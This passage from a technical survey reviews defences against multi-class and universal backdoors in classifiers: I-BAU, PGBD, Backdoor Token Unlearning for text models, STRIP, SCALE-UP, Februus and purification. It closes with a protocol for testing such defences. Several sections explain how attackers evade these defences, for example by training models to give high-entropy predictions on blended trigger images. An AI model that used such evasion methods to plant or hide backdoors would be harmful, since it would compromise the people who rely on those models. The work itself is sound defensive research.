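Fine-tuning would work better if the trusted images contained the triggers alongside correct labels. Neural Cleanse tries to provide this by reconstructing triggers class by class. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, replace those separate searches with a single one that needs no target class. Their method, I-BAU, looks for weights θ that solve

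min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ C} (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the *n* trusted images and their correct labels, and δ is a change to the image with a size of at most *C*. The inner part finds the change that does most to raise the loss for the correct labels, whichever wrong classes result. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct labels despite the change. Unlike the changes in ordinary adversarial training, δ has to work on all the images at once, as a trigger does.

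Alternating between the two parts turned out to be unstable. In 20 runs of this simple version, ASR varied widely and fell slowly and erratically. I-BAU therefore takes into account that the worst δ changes when the weights change. If *H* is the average loss above, each update follows the gradient

∂*H*/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂*H*/∂δ

The first term is the effect of the weights on the loss with δ held fixed, and the second is their effect through δ. Computing dδ/dθ exactly would take too much computation, so Zeng and colleagues approximate it with a few rounds of an iterative solver. I-BAU then repeats three steps: search for a harmful change starting from δ = 0, compute this gradient, and update the weights.

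Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on two kinds of multi-class backdoor, using 5,000 clean images and a poison rate of 20%. In the all-to-all attack, one trigger made the model classify images from each class as the next class. In the other, seven triggers each had their own target class. The table gives ASR in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | Dataset | No defence | Fine-Pruning | NAD | I-BAU |
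|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | CIFAR-10 | 85.0 (86.4) | 66.5 (84.5) | 2.3 (75.7) | 10.5 (80.3) |
| All-to-all | GTSRB | 95.4 (97.1) | 67.3 (99.5) | 0.4 (25.5) | 0.04 (99.1) |
| Seven targets | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 (86.0) | 73.2 (83.4) | 10.9 (77.4) | 13.0 (77.4) |
| Seven targets | GTSRB | 99.4 (97.2) | 9.4 (99.4) | 11.6 (10.8) | 4.2 (99.1) |

The all-to-all result on GTSRB is the best evidence that a repair method can work against a backdoor with many target classes. I-BAU almost eliminated a backdoor with 43 target classes, and clean accuracy rose because the network learned from 5,000 additional clean images. NAD ruined the same model. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to NAD's default settings, which flip images at random and so change the meaning of road signs.

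I-BAU did less well on CIFAR-10, losing 6.0 points of accuracy against the all-to-all attack and 8.5 against the seven triggers, far more than the two points that Schneider and colleagues allowed. The losses were this large partly because Zeng and colleagues ran I-BAU until its accuracy had fallen to roughly the level of the most effective competitor. Stopping earlier would have preserved more accuracy but removed less of the backdoor.

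Fine-Pruning did much worse here against the all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 than in Wang and colleagues' tests, where it left an attack success rate of 5.8%. They gave it twice as many clean images and used a different network, and either difference might explain the gap.

I-BAU also needs relatively little data and computing time. With only 100 clean images, it reduced the ASR of a single-target backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 99.96% to 4.0%, although accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Reducing the ASR of a single-target backdoor to below 20% took an average of about seven seconds on CIFAR-10 and eight on GTSRB, compared with 385 and 1,865 seconds for Neural Cleanse. I-BAU needed more rounds against attacks with several targets, but Zeng and colleagues still describe it as efficient there.

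The size limit *C* would have to be raised for a universal backdoor on ImageNet-1K. Zeng and colleagues used *C* = 10 for images 32 pixels wide. The corner grid covers 1,920 pixels with three colour values each, or 5,760 values in total. Turning a mid-grey area into black and white squares changes each value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the size of the change is √(5,760 × 0.25), or about 38. A search limited to 10 could find only a faint version of the grid. Raising the limit may be harmless, as Zeng and colleagues found that a large *C* had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy.

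A harder problem is that each search returns only one change, while the attacker has a thousand triggers. If the triggers share elements, each round might weaken many of them, but if they are unrelated, it might remove just one. A developer could search for several changes at once, each on a different group of trusted images, and penalise similarity between them. This would take more computation per round, and no one seems to have tested it on a thousand targets.

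### Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense

A and colleagues use the positions of the classes inside the network. Their method, Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD), assumes that a trigger moves an image's internal representation from its true class towards the target class, and trains the network to avoid such movements:

1. Run the trusted images through the network and record the outputs of the last convolutional layer. Group each class's outputs into three clusters and average the cluster centres to get the class's prototype *P*_c.
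2. For each class *c*, compute the vector *V*_c = *P*_t − *P*_c, which points from the class to the target class *t*.
3. Fine-tune the network with the loss *L*_o + λ*L*_s, where *L*_o is the ordinary classification loss and λ is usually 10.
4. Update the prototypes every five epochs.

The new term *L*_s is the cosine of the angle between *V*_c and the gradient of ‖f(x) − *P*_c‖², where f(x) is the layer's output for image x. This gradient points from the prototype to the image, so *L*_s is high when an image has moved away from its own class in the direction of the target. Computing the vectors in the representation space of a large pre-trained model is optional, but usually preserves more clean accuracy.

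The basic method requires *t*, which A and colleagues suggest getting from Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse can't infer an all-to-all attack, so they tried two workarounds. In the first, the defender knows which class the attack maps each class to and computes each vector accordingly. In the second, called NT-PGBD, the defender treats every class as the target in turn. The table gives the results for all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, again with clean accuracy in brackets.

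| Trigger | No defence | Targets known | All classes in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 85.1 (89.6) | 1.8 (89.9) | 1.0 (91.2) |
| Trojan (larger patch) | 81.5 (93.4) | 5.3 (89.8) | 10.5 (87.2) |
| Blended | 66.3 (92.9) | 3.6 (88.3) | 5.3 (86.6) |

A and colleagues write that NT-PGBD does better than the version with known targets, but this is true only for the small patch. They think NT-PGBD works because the network learns an all-to-all trigger as part of every class, so going through all the classes removes the trigger from each one.

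Only NT-PGBD suits a universal backdoor, because each class can lead to any of the other 999 and no single vector per class would work. Training time grows with the number of classes because each needs at least one epoch, but these epochs cover only the trusted images. On ImageNet-1K, 1,000 epochs with 12,800 images would process 12.8 million images, equivalent to about ten passes through the full training set, which is manageable compared with the 90 passes that Schneider and colleagues used for training. A defender might do better to choose a new target for every batch, because otherwise the network would train against the first class for one epoch and then not again for the next 999.

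The loss of clean accuracy is a greater worry. On CIFAR-100, with a single target class, NT-PGBD cut the attack success rate of an image-warping trigger from 91.5% to 0.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.5%. The listed accuracy losses for three other triggers are between 8 and 21 points, but the same three pairs of figures also appear in the results for a dataset of celebrity faces, so at least some of them must be copying errors.

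Results on TinyImageNet suggest how much harder repair becomes with more classes. Each backdoor tested has a single target class, and the PGBD results are for the basic version, which is given that class.

| Trigger | No defence | I-BAU | PGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 94.9 (57.1) | 74.1 (49.6) | 18.4 (48.5) |
| Trojan | 98.6 (56.9) | 86.1 (48.4) | 21.1 (41.2) |
| Blended | 95.6 (57.0) | 63.8 (49.3) | 14.1 (42.0) |

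I-BAU left most of the backdoor in place and still lost about eight points of accuracy. PGBD removed much more but lost between 9 and 16 points. The comparison even favoured I-BAU, because A and colleagues kept the version of each competing model with the best combination of accuracy and ASR. A real defender couldn't choose a version this way, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

The defences' weaker results on TinyImageNet could be due to the low poison rate as well as the number of classes. A and colleagues poisoned 1% of that dataset, and they point out that the defences did considerably better in their original papers, at a rate of 10%. On CIFAR-100, where they poisoned 10%, I-BAU reduced ASR to 7.1% or less. A universal backdoor on ImageNet-1K combines more classes with a poison rate as low as 0.16%, so the defences may do poorly against it under either explanation.

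### Backdoor Token Unlearning

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair for language models that classify text. Such a model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token (a word or part of a word). Jiang and colleagues found that when they trained only the embeddings on poisoned data, those of trigger words changed much more than others. Their method, BTU, trains the embeddings in three rounds with slightly different set-ups and flags the 5% of tokens that change most in each round. In each flagged embedding, it replaces only the numbers that changed more than average with the corresponding numbers from a meaningless padding token's embedding. It then briefly fine-tunes the model on clean text. The defender needs the poisoned training data, so BTU is unsuitable for a model that somebody else trained.

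Jiang and colleagues tested BTU against attacks with several triggers on SST-2, a set of film reviews that a model classifies as positive or negative. They report that BTU cut the average ASR from 100% to 6.69% when the triggers were rare words and to 15.57% when they were whole sentences. The three word-trigger results in their table average 6.96%, so the 6.69% figure may have two digits swapped. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

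Only one of the three set-ups had more than one target class. It used two triggers, one for each class. After repair, the attack success rate was 7.1% when the triggers were words and 7.7% when they were sentences. The repaired models also misclassified about 9% of reviews that contained no trigger, so the triggers had almost no effect. This result doesn't show how well the method would work with a hundred classes, because the task had only two.

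BTU would also be hard to adapt to images. A trigger word has its own embedding, which the defender can change without affecting other words, but a convolutional network has no separate embedding for a pixel or a small square. Even in a language model, the backdoor was easy to isolate only in the embeddings. When Jiang and colleagues tried a similar repair on the five layers above the embeddings, setting the weights that had changed most to zero, accuracy dropped from about 91% to between 50% and 81%, while ASR remained between 23% and 91%.

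### Tests with a hundred or more targets

No repair method from 2025 or 2026 seems to have succeeded in a published test with 100 or more target classes. Studies whose datasets have that many classes tend to use a single target. For example, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* includes TinyImageNet, but its standard attack poisons 10% of the data and uses one target for all 200 classes.

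*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) comes closer by testing both large scale and several targets, though in separate experiments. Its method, OrthoPurify, deletes certain directions from the weight changes made during fine-tuning. The paper argues that a backdoor, whether it has one target or several, must use directions at right angles to those of the real task. In an image-captioning test with several targets, the repair did not reduce the quality of ordinary captions. Another test used ImageNet-1K classification, but with a BadNets attack.

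A universal backdoor might violate that assumption, because its triggers follow the features that separate the real classes. OrthoPurify also starts from a fine-tuned pre-trained model, whereas Schneider and colleagues poisoned models trained from scratch. It would better suit someone who fine-tunes a trusted pre-trained model on scraped images. A useful test for that setting would be to plant a universal backdoor during fine-tuning and measure how much its directions overlap with those of the classes.

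Any such test should use realistic trusted images. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) tests repair methods with different kinds of clean data and finds that they work much less well when the images differ from the original training set, as images from a separate source may. The paper proposes Guided Input Calibration, which learns a transformation that makes the trusted images more like the training data. The suspect model guides this transformation, so a defender facing a universal backdoor should check that the transformation does not reproduce parts of the triggers.

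## Screening and cleaning images

A defender can screen or clean each image as it reaches the finished model, without changing the training data or the model. Screening rejects an image that seems to contain a trigger. Cleaning removes whatever might be a trigger, and the model classifies what remains. Screening suits a system that can refuse an input or pass it to a person. A self-driving car can't reject an image of a road sign, so it has to clean the image instead. A defender who has trained a first model on suspect data can also use either method on the training images.

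### STRIP

The best-known screen comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*. It relies on a trigger overriding everything else in the picture. If one blends a photograph of a cat with one of a lorry, an ordinary model becomes unsure. If the cat picture contains a strong trigger, the model still picks the target class with confidence. The method has four steps:

1. Blend the incoming image with each of *N* clean images chosen at random.
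2. Run the blends through the model and record the probability *p*ₙᵢ that it gives to class *i* for blend *n*.
3. Compute the average entropy, *H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *p*ₙᵢ log₂ *p*ₙᵢ.
4. Flag the image if *H* is below a cutoff.

*H* is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one class for every blend, and highest when it assigns every class the same probability. To set the cutoff, the defender measures *H* on clean images, fits a normal distribution to the results and chooses the value that would reject, say, 1% of clean images.

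Gao, Xu and colleagues describe *H* as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how uncertain the prediction is for each blend separately. If a model classified one blend as "cat" and the next as "lorry", both with high confidence, *H* would be low even though the predicted class had changed. A reimplementation of STRIP should therefore also record how often the predicted class changes.

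In tests with 100 blends per image, STRIP caught every triggered image on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with a cutoff that rejected 1% of clean images. Its worst result was on MNIST digits with a nine-pixel square as the trigger, where it missed 1.85% of triggered images.

Gao, Xu and colleagues planted ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 model, each targeting a different class. All ten worked 100% of the time. With a cutoff that rejected 0.5% of clean images, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any target. STRIP checks each image separately, so it doesn't need clean classes for comparison, and the number of blends doesn't grow with the number of classes.

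A trigger that works only on certain kinds of object is harder for STRIP to detect, because blending also hides the object. Gao, Xu and colleagues planted a trigger that made the model classify images from seven CIFAR-10 classes as "horse", with an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.2%. Clean and triggered images had different entropy distributions, but a defender would need triggered examples to set the cutoff. The researchers concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers. All-to-X attacks also depend on the image's true class, so they should cause the same difficulty.

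### STRIP on a universal backdoor

Schneider and colleagues measured STRIP's performance on their universal backdoor by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. STRIP's AUC was 0.879 for the corner grid and 0.687 for the blended trigger. In the same tests, STRIP missed 39% of grids and 68% of blended triggers while rejecting 10% of clean images.

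The number of targets can't explain this by itself, given the result with ten CIFAR-10 triggers. The faintness of a trigger isn't enough to explain it either. Gao, Xu and colleagues blended a cartoon cat over whole CIFAR-10 images at 30% strength, and STRIP separated the triggered images from the clean ones without error. STRIP missed a small trigger at 10% strength only 0.1% of the time.

A more likely explanation is that the network learns each trigger of a universal backdoor less firmly. The triggers are also easy to confuse, since those of similar classes differ in only a few of the 30 elements. If blending obscures a few squares, the trigger for "beagle" may look like the one for another breed, and the model's uncertainty between the two raises *H*. A defender could test this by adding the probabilities of closely related classes before calculating the entropy.

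Some triggered images that a screen misses are harmless because they no longer reach the target class. On CIFAR-10, Gao, Xu and colleagues found that this was true of most of those that STRIP missed. A weak universal backdoor fails on about a fifth of triggered images, and these may account for part of the 39%. The most useful figure for a run-time screen is the share of triggered images that both pass the screen and reach the target.

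STRIP takes fairly little computation. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to an ordinary classification time of 4.6 milliseconds. Using a hundred blends for every image in ImageNet-1K would require 128 million classifications. Each classification takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step on the same image, so the total would equal about 33 of the 90 training passes.

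### False alarms in a large training set

Suppose a defender uses STRIP to filter ImageNet-1K, with 1.28 million images of which 2,000 contain a poisoned corner grid. If STRIP rejects 10% of clean images and misses 39% of poisoned ones, it flags about 128,000 clean images to catch about 1,220 poisoned ones. In general, the share of flagged images that are poisoned is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the poison rate, *t* the share of poisoned images caught and *f* the share of clean images flagged. Here it is 0.9%. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%.

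Checking every flagged image would take one person about 180 hours at five seconds per image. Deleting them all instead would leave 780 poisoned images, well below the 2,000 that Schneider and colleagues showed to be enough for the attack, so deletion might stop it. If the misses were random, 15% of classes would keep both of their poisoned images, 48% would keep one and 37% would keep none.

Deleting a tenth of the dataset with STRIP is less drastic than deleting 40%, as BaDLoss does, but the clean images lost would mostly be the clearest examples, because STRIP flags images that the model recognises confidently even when they are blended with other images. Distinctive classes such as zebras might therefore lose many more images than others.

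An attacker can also respond by adding more poisoned images or using a different trigger. If the attacker added 8,000 blended images, STRIP would miss about 5,440, and 5,000 were enough for an attack success rate of 74.9%.

When STRIP screens incoming images, a 10% false-alarm rate means rejecting one ordinary image in ten, which few services could accept. If 39% of triggered images pass, an attacker who submits three has a 77% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the outcomes are independent. However, the rejected attempts might alert the operator.

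An attacker who controls the training data can design the poison to counter STRIP. Gao, Xu and colleagues added ten blended, randomly labelled copies of every poisoned image, which trained the model to give high-entropy predictions for blends that contain the trigger. ASR was still 99.95%, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. However, *H* rose above 3 for clean images, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes, which is itself a sign of the attack. For a universal backdoor with 2,000 poisoned images, this method would add 20,000 images, raising the poison rate to about 1.7%.

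### Scaling the pixels or the parameters

*SCALE-UP* (2023) presents a screen that needs only the model's predicted labels. It can work with no clean images, or with a few from each class. The defender makes several copies of the incoming image, multiplies all the pixel values in each copy by a different factor, and treats the image as suspicious if a high share of the copies keep the original label.

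Invisible triggers may defeat it. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) includes a small test on 20 road signs from one class, with a cutoff of 0.5. The scores were very similar with and without the trigger.

The corner grid of the universal backdoor may suit SCALE-UP better. Multiplying pixel values leaves black squares black and white squares at maximum brightness, so the grid would remain intact while the rest of the picture washed out. The coloured squares of the unrelated triggers would change. A developer could test both kinds of trigger in a few minutes on a model with a known backdoor.

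*IBD-PSC* (2024) applies the same idea to the model. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise the outputs of the preceding layer and then multiply them by learned factors. IBD-PSC amplifies the parameters of some of these layers, using an algorithm to choose how many. The model's confidence on clean images then varies, while its confidence on triggered images stays much the same. The method was tested against thirteen attacks. Unlike SCALE-UP, it requires access to the model's weights.

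In the tests by Wang and colleagues described earlier, IBD-PSC worked much better against One-to-N attacks than against all-to-X attacks. At a poison rate of 0.2%, neither IBD-PSC nor SCALE-UP made much difference to ordinary all-to-X attacks. With five targets, ASR was 50.7% without a defence, 52.2% with SCALE-UP and 45.7% with IBD-PSC. With ten, the figures were 43.8%, 37.9% and 35.0%. But these results include the effect of the unlearning step, which was applied to five times as many images as were poisoned and may partly explain the weak results. The detectors might work better for screening incoming images one by one.

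Like One-to-N, a universal backdoor has a separate trigger for each target. This gives some reason to expect IBD-PSC to work against it, if the network overfits to each trigger.

### Invisible universal triggers

Lin and colleagues ran the most direct test of these screens on an invisible universal backdoor. They link similar classes in a graph and train a graph network to produce a noise pattern for each class. The network is trained to keep the patterns faint and to make an openly available classifier choose the target class when a pattern is added to an image.

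Lin and colleagues measure how faint a trigger is by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20 log₁₀(255/*e*) for a typical change of *e* brightness levels. Their usual setting of 30 corresponds to a change of about 8 of the 255 levels. The blended trigger of Schneider and colleagues has a PSNR of 19.3, or a change of about 28 levels.

The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K. Two of the detectors examine the model instead of individual images. BARBIE raises an alarm once it counts five violations of limits derived from clean models. MM-BD measures how strongly any input can make the model favour each class over the others, and raises an alarm if the largest value is too extreme compared with the rest (p < 0.05).

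| Poison rate | ASR, no defence | STRIP (AUC) | SCALE-UP (AUC) | IBD-PSC (AUC) | BARBIE (violations) | MM-BD (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 72.0% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.075 |
| 0.39% | 85.8% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.120 |
| 0.62% | 93.8% | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.129 |

With two poisoned images per class, a poison rate of 0.16%, the attack in Lin and colleagues' paper reached an ASR of 72.0%, far above the 0.4% that Schneider and colleagues' blended trigger achieved with the same number of poisoned images. The abstract of Lin and colleagues' paper gives an ASR of "up to 91.3%" under poison rates as low as 0.16%, but the 91.3% probably belongs to a poison rate of 0.62%. At that rate, adding the reductions from the repair tests back to the remaining ASR gives exactly 91.3% in all three cases.

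Neither model detector, BARBIE or MM-BD, raised an alarm. BARBIE came within one violation of its limit at the highest poison rate, and Lin and colleagues had only a few clean models to calibrate it with, so a different calibration might have caught the attack. MM-BD's p-values moved further from the alarm threshold as the poison rate increased. This may be because more classes had acquired strong backdoors, leaving fewer normal classes for comparison. Neural Cleanse has the same weakness.

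At a poison rate of 0.16%, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.27, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it usually ranked a triggered image as less suspicious than a clean one. Lin and colleagues call the attack undetectable at this rate, but reversing IBD-PSC's ranking would give an AUC of 0.73, and reversing STRIP's would give 0.69. A defender wouldn't know in advance which way to rank the images, since IBD-PSC's AUC was above 0.5 at the higher poison rates. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores might work in either case, but it would cause more false alarms.

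Because of how Lin and colleagues train their triggers, the patterns already push a clean classifier towards the target class. This makes them partly adversarial perturbations and complicates comparison with other backdoors. Some of the ASR may therefore not come from the poison. A developer can measure how much by testing a model trained on clean data on images with the triggers added. A method that removes only backdoors could not eliminate this part, which may help explain why fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD lowered ASR by only 3.6 to 7.8 points. Adversarial training might work better against these triggers than against a black-and-white grid.

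The choice of network had a larger effect than any of the repairs. With 0.16% poison, ASR was 79.4% on a ResNet-50 but only 5.1% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. With 0.62% poison, ASR on the transformer was 75.4%. Switching to a transformer would also reduce clean accuracy, which was about 61% for the transformer and 70% for the ResNet-18. An attacker could also use a transformer as the stand-in model when designing the triggers.

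### Removing part of the image

Cleaning avoids the decision about which images to reject. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, a paper first released under the name DeepCleanse, treat every incoming image as if it might contain a trigger:

1. Classify the image and use Grad-CAM, a method for explaining predictions, to find the region that contributed most to the answer.
2. Replace that region with a plain box.
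3. Fill in the box with a generative network trained to restore missing parts of pictures.
4. Classify the restored image with the same model.

Grad-CAM works with the outputs of the last convolutional layer. Each filter *i* in that layer produces a map *a*ᵢ of where in the image it responds. If *y* is the model's score for the predicted class, the heat map is

max(0, Σᵢ αᵢ*a*ᵢ)

where αᵢ is the average gradient of *y* with respect to *a*ᵢ over all positions. A sensitivity setting controls how much of the hot region to remove. The defender chooses the setting that removes as much as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out images by more than 2%.

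The third step, restoring the removed region, matters because skipping it lowered accuracy by as much as ten points. The defender can train the generative network on unlabelled clean pictures by cutting out random boxes and having the network fill them in. Two other networks are trained to distinguish real pictures from restored ones, one using the whole image and the other using the filled region.

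Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe tested the method on four datasets with 10% of the training images poisoned and one target class each.

| Dataset | Classes | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 100% | 0.00% | 96.8% | 95.1% | 96.6% |
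| Belgian road signs | 62 | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 170 | 100% | 0.00% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 91.8% |

According to the abstract, the method causes no loss of performance, but clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on GTSRB and 1.4 on the Belgian signs. On both datasets, the model did better on images that had contained a trigger than on clean ones. This is probably because the most influential region of a clean image is part of the object itself, so the method damages information the model needs. When a trigger is present, the method removes it and leaves the road sign intact.

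The method needs no target label, so the number of targets should not affect it. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe also planted several triggers in a face-recognition model, each with its own target person. Cleaning reduced ASR from 100% to 0.04%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The whole study used five different triggers, so this model probably had at most five targets among its 170 classes.

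Cleaning also had some success against a trigger that worked only on 50 of the 170 people, a case STRIP handles poorly. ASR fell from 98.0% to 15.2%, although the restored images were harder to recognise, with an accuracy of 83.6%. This was a single-target attack, but the result makes cleaning worth trying against all-to-X backdoors.

This method looks well suited to the universal backdoor's corner grid, which covers 3.8% of the image. Accuracy on GTSRB began to fall only when triggers covered more than about 14%. With a trigger that covered a quarter of the image, ASR stayed at 1.9% but accuracy dropped to 80.6%. However, Grad-CAM might locate only part of the grid. The remaining squares could then resemble the trigger for a different class, and the model would still misclassify the image, though not as the attacker intended. A test should therefore measure accuracy on the restored images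 as well as ASR.

Removing the trigger region is poorly suited to blended and invisible triggers, because they cover the whole image. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe excluded noise-like triggers from their threat model. In their experiments, an attacker who knew about the defence could train the model to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM, but this lowered both ASR and clean accuracy. The attack also requires control over training, which someone who only poisons data doesn't have.

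The whole process took between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image on an ordinary graphics card. At 30 milliseconds, cleaning all 1.28 million ImageNet-1K images would take about 11 hours. A defender could train a first model, clean the images, then train a second model on the cleaned images. Removing the grid from a lorry labelled "beagle" would leave an ordinary labelling error, and 2,000 of those should do little harm.

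### Rebuilding the whole image

A defender can use a generative model to rebuild the entire image when the trigger is spread across it. One option is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. The defender adds noise to the incoming image and has the model remove it, hoping that this also removes the trigger. This approach, called purification, also needs no target label or list of suspicious images.

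Adding noise to an image and restoring it with a generative model should work better against some triggers than others, depending on their pattern as well as their strength. The invisible triggers of Lin and colleagues change each pixel by about 8 brightness levels, so moderate noise would easily exceed them. But noise alone may not be enough, because the pattern extends over about 150,000 colour values and a network can combine weak evidence from all of them. The generative model also has to treat the pattern as noise and leave it out of the restored picture.

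The blended universal backdoor may be harder to purify. It divides the image into 30 large rectangles and tints each with one of two colours. A generative model could easily preserve the tints as part of the scene, since lighting and background also vary in real photographs. Removing them would require adding so much noise that the model would have to regenerate much of the picture.

Adding more noise also damages clean images more. ImageNet-1K includes many dog breeds that differ only in small details, and a restored picture might show a convincing dog of the wrong breed. A developer should therefore measure clean accuracy for each class at several noise levels rather than rely on how the images look. A diffusion model may also need many passes through a large network for every incoming image, whereas STRIP on GTSRB needed only ten extra runs of the classifier.

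The generative model's own training data can be another weakness. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe describe unlabelled images as cheap, but they also assume that these images are clean. If a defender trains the generative model on the same scraped collection as the classifier, its training images will also contain the triggers, and it might learn to restore them. Using a separate collection reduces this risk. The defender can also plant a known trigger in some of the generative model's training images and check whether it reappears in the restored images.

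## Testing a claimed defence

No published test seems to have tried any of these methods against all the main kinds of multi-class backdoor. A developer who adapts one of them, or a customer who is offered one, has to run that test. It has five steps:

1. Fix what the defender knows, what he can spend and how much accuracy he can afford to lose.
2. Choose the attacks, poison rates and datasets.
3. Tune the defence on attacks that are not in the test.
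4. Measure attack success and clean accuracy for each class.
5. Have someone who knows how the defence works try to defeat it.

### Conditions to fix in advance

Before the first run, the tester should write down numerical limits for the eight requirements for a defence, since it is tempting to loosen the limits once the results are in.

The tester first has to state whether the defender has the training data or only the finished model, and whether the defender knows the poison rate or the type of trigger. Defenders usually know neither. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, fit every filter on the clean and poisoned data mixed together, because a real defender can't separate them. A filter calibrated on data known to be clean would have an unfair advantage.

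To measure the resources a defence needs, the tester should count every trusted image, including those used only to choose a cutoff, and express computing time as a multiple of one ordinary training run.

A defence should lose at most two points of accuracy, the limit used by Schneider and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, so that results are comparable with theirs. The rule for stopping the defence must depend only on clean images, because a defender without the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR).

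The tester also needs a limit on ASR itself, which should depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. If a trigger works with probability *a* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. With three attempts, an attacker has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once if the ASR is 20%, and a 14% chance if it is 5%.

### Choosing the attacks

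The table lists attacks that together cover the kinds of multi-class backdoor described earlier. Researchers have used these settings, so the tester can check the backdoors against published results.

| Attack | Settings | Difficulty for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Universal backdoor, visible grid | ImageNet-1K, 2,000 and 8,000 poisoned images | Very few poisoned images per class |
| Universal backdoor, invisible triggers | ImageNet-1K, 2,000 and 8,000 | Nothing for a person to see |
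| Unrelated patch for each class | ImageNet-1K, 8,000 | No elements shared between triggers |
| All-to-X | CIFAR-100, with 10, 50 and 100 targets | Target depends on the true class |
| Marksman | TinyImageNet, 10% poison | Trigger differs from image to image |
| Simultaneous attacks | GTSRB, six attacks | Several types of trigger at once |
| Clean-label attack on all classes | As in *FFCBA* | Labels match the images |
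| Single-target patch | Any of these datasets | None; checks that the defence is working |

At least one dataset should have 100 or more classes, because some defences become slow with many classes and the attack itself may need them to work well. Lin and colleagues' invisible triggers had an ASR of 72.0% on ImageNet-1K at a poison rate of 0.16%, but 23.3% on CIFAR-10. They say ten classes are too few for the triggers to reinforce one another. A developer who chose CIFAR-10 to save time would be testing against a much weaker attack.

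Tests should run each attack at several poison rates, including one at which it only just works. Filters that look for groups of poisoned images work better at higher rates, while fine-tuning and Anti-Backdoor Learning did better at lower ones. A rate is too low for a test if the network doesn't learn the attack. Wang and colleagues found that, at a rate of 0.5% on TinyImageNet, networks learned neither the ordinary all-to-X attack nor their improved version.

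Invisible triggers that are unrelated to each other would be a useful addition to the tests, since they combine two difficulties. Lin and colleagues made something close to this by removing the links between classes from the graph that generates their triggers. At the usual faintness, this cut ASR from 91.3% to 15.1%. With pixel changes of about 13 brightness levels instead of 8, the unlinked triggers reached 83.9%, so that version would make a better test.

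A defence needs more than one test run per setting. When Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse against two targets, five runs at one poison rate gave a mean ASR of 74.6% with a standard deviation of 33.7 points. The standard error of the mean is 15 points, so a second defence with a mean of 55% might be no better. Results also vary with the network architecture. Alex and colleagues ran BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 with six architectures, and among the five that kept clean accuracy above 80%, mean ASR ranged from 4.5% to 16.5%.

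These tests take a lot of computation. A filter that trains one model to find the poison and another on the remaining data needs two full training runs for every attack, poison rate and repeat. Six attacks at two poison rates with three repeats would take 72 runs. A developer can test the universal backdoor at 2,000 images first and skip the remaining runs if the defence fails.

### What a ready-made benchmark covers

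A benchmark saves the tester from reimplementing every method. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) may be the largest, with 20 attacks and 32 defences on four datasets and four network architectures. With five poison rates, this comes to 11,492 combinations of attack and defence. An older benchmark, TrojanZoo, has eight attacks and 14 defences.

The July 2024 version of BackdoorBench has little coverage of attacks with many target classes. Its attacks include Marksman, which can target any class, and BadNets, which an attacker can set up as all-to-all, but no universal backdoor. Wu and colleagues classify the attacks by what the attacker controls, what the trigger looks like, how it combines with the image and whether the labels stay correct, but not by the number of target classes. A good average score on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a defence can handle a thousand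 targets.

The benchmark is still a good starting point. Its code has separate modules for attacks and defences and can produce poisoned datasets, so a developer could add a universal backdoor and run the existing defences against it. This would also provide a fair comparison. Wu and colleagues consider fair comparisons rare because most papers test a new method against few earlier ones, on few models and datasets.

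### Tuning on other attacks

Most defences have settings such as a cutoff, a learning rate or a number of training steps. If a developer chooses them by looking at ASR on the test attacks, the results will be better than a real defender could expect.

Running a tuned defence unchanged on other datasets, as Alex and colleagues did, tests whether its settings work on new images. Testing whether they work on new triggers also requires different types of attack, and nearly all of the attacks in that study were of the same types as before.

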